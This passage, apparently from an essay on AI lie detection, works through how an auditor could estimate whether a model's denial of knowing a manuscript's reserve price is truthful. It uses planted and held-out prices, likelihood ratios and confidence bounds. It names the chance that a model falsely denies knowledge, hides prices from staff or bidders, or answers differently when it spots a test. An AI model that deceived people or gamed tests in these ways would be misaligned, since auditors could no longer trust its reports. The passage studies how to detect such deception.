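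She should withdraw this verdict if she discovers that the model had a reason to hide prices from staff, that it recognised the invented manuscripts as a test and answered differently because of it, or that it can use the real reserve price. The last discovery would show that the model's denial about this manuscript was false, though one false denial would not refute her estimate of how often such denials are true.

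An auditor with the ambitious aim has to leave out the 50 percent, because a doubter may not accept it, and therefore also the 89 percent. She can report only what follows from the records and the answers:

Researchers trained the audited model on 100 randomly chosen reserve prices and left out another 100. It denied knowing 10 of the prices it was trained on and 85 of those left out. An outside model showed almost no difference between the two groups. For these prices, the audited model's denials therefore depended on whether it had been trained on the price.

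A reader who thinks the real manuscript resembles the invented ones can apply the ratio of 8.5 to their own starting probability. The ambitious auditor would have to withdraw her verdict if the training records were wrong, the prices had not been chosen randomly, or the questions had revealed which prices were planted. She would not have to withdraw it if she learned that the model hides prices from bidders, because she made no claim about bidders.

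Neither auditor could claim 95 percent confidence that the model lacks the real price. Going from 50 percent to 95 percent would take a likelihood ratio of 19. If the model still denied 85 percent of absent prices, its rate of false denials would have to be below 4.5 percent. With 100 planted prices, the upper end of the interval would fall below that level only if the model made no false denials, because even one would put it at 5.4 percent. Cooney and colleagues call claims at about this level of confidence the "strong hope" for lie detection and consider them well out of reach of current methods. They recommend presenting such a claim as an argument that lists its evidence and assumptions, so that readers can see which parts still need support.
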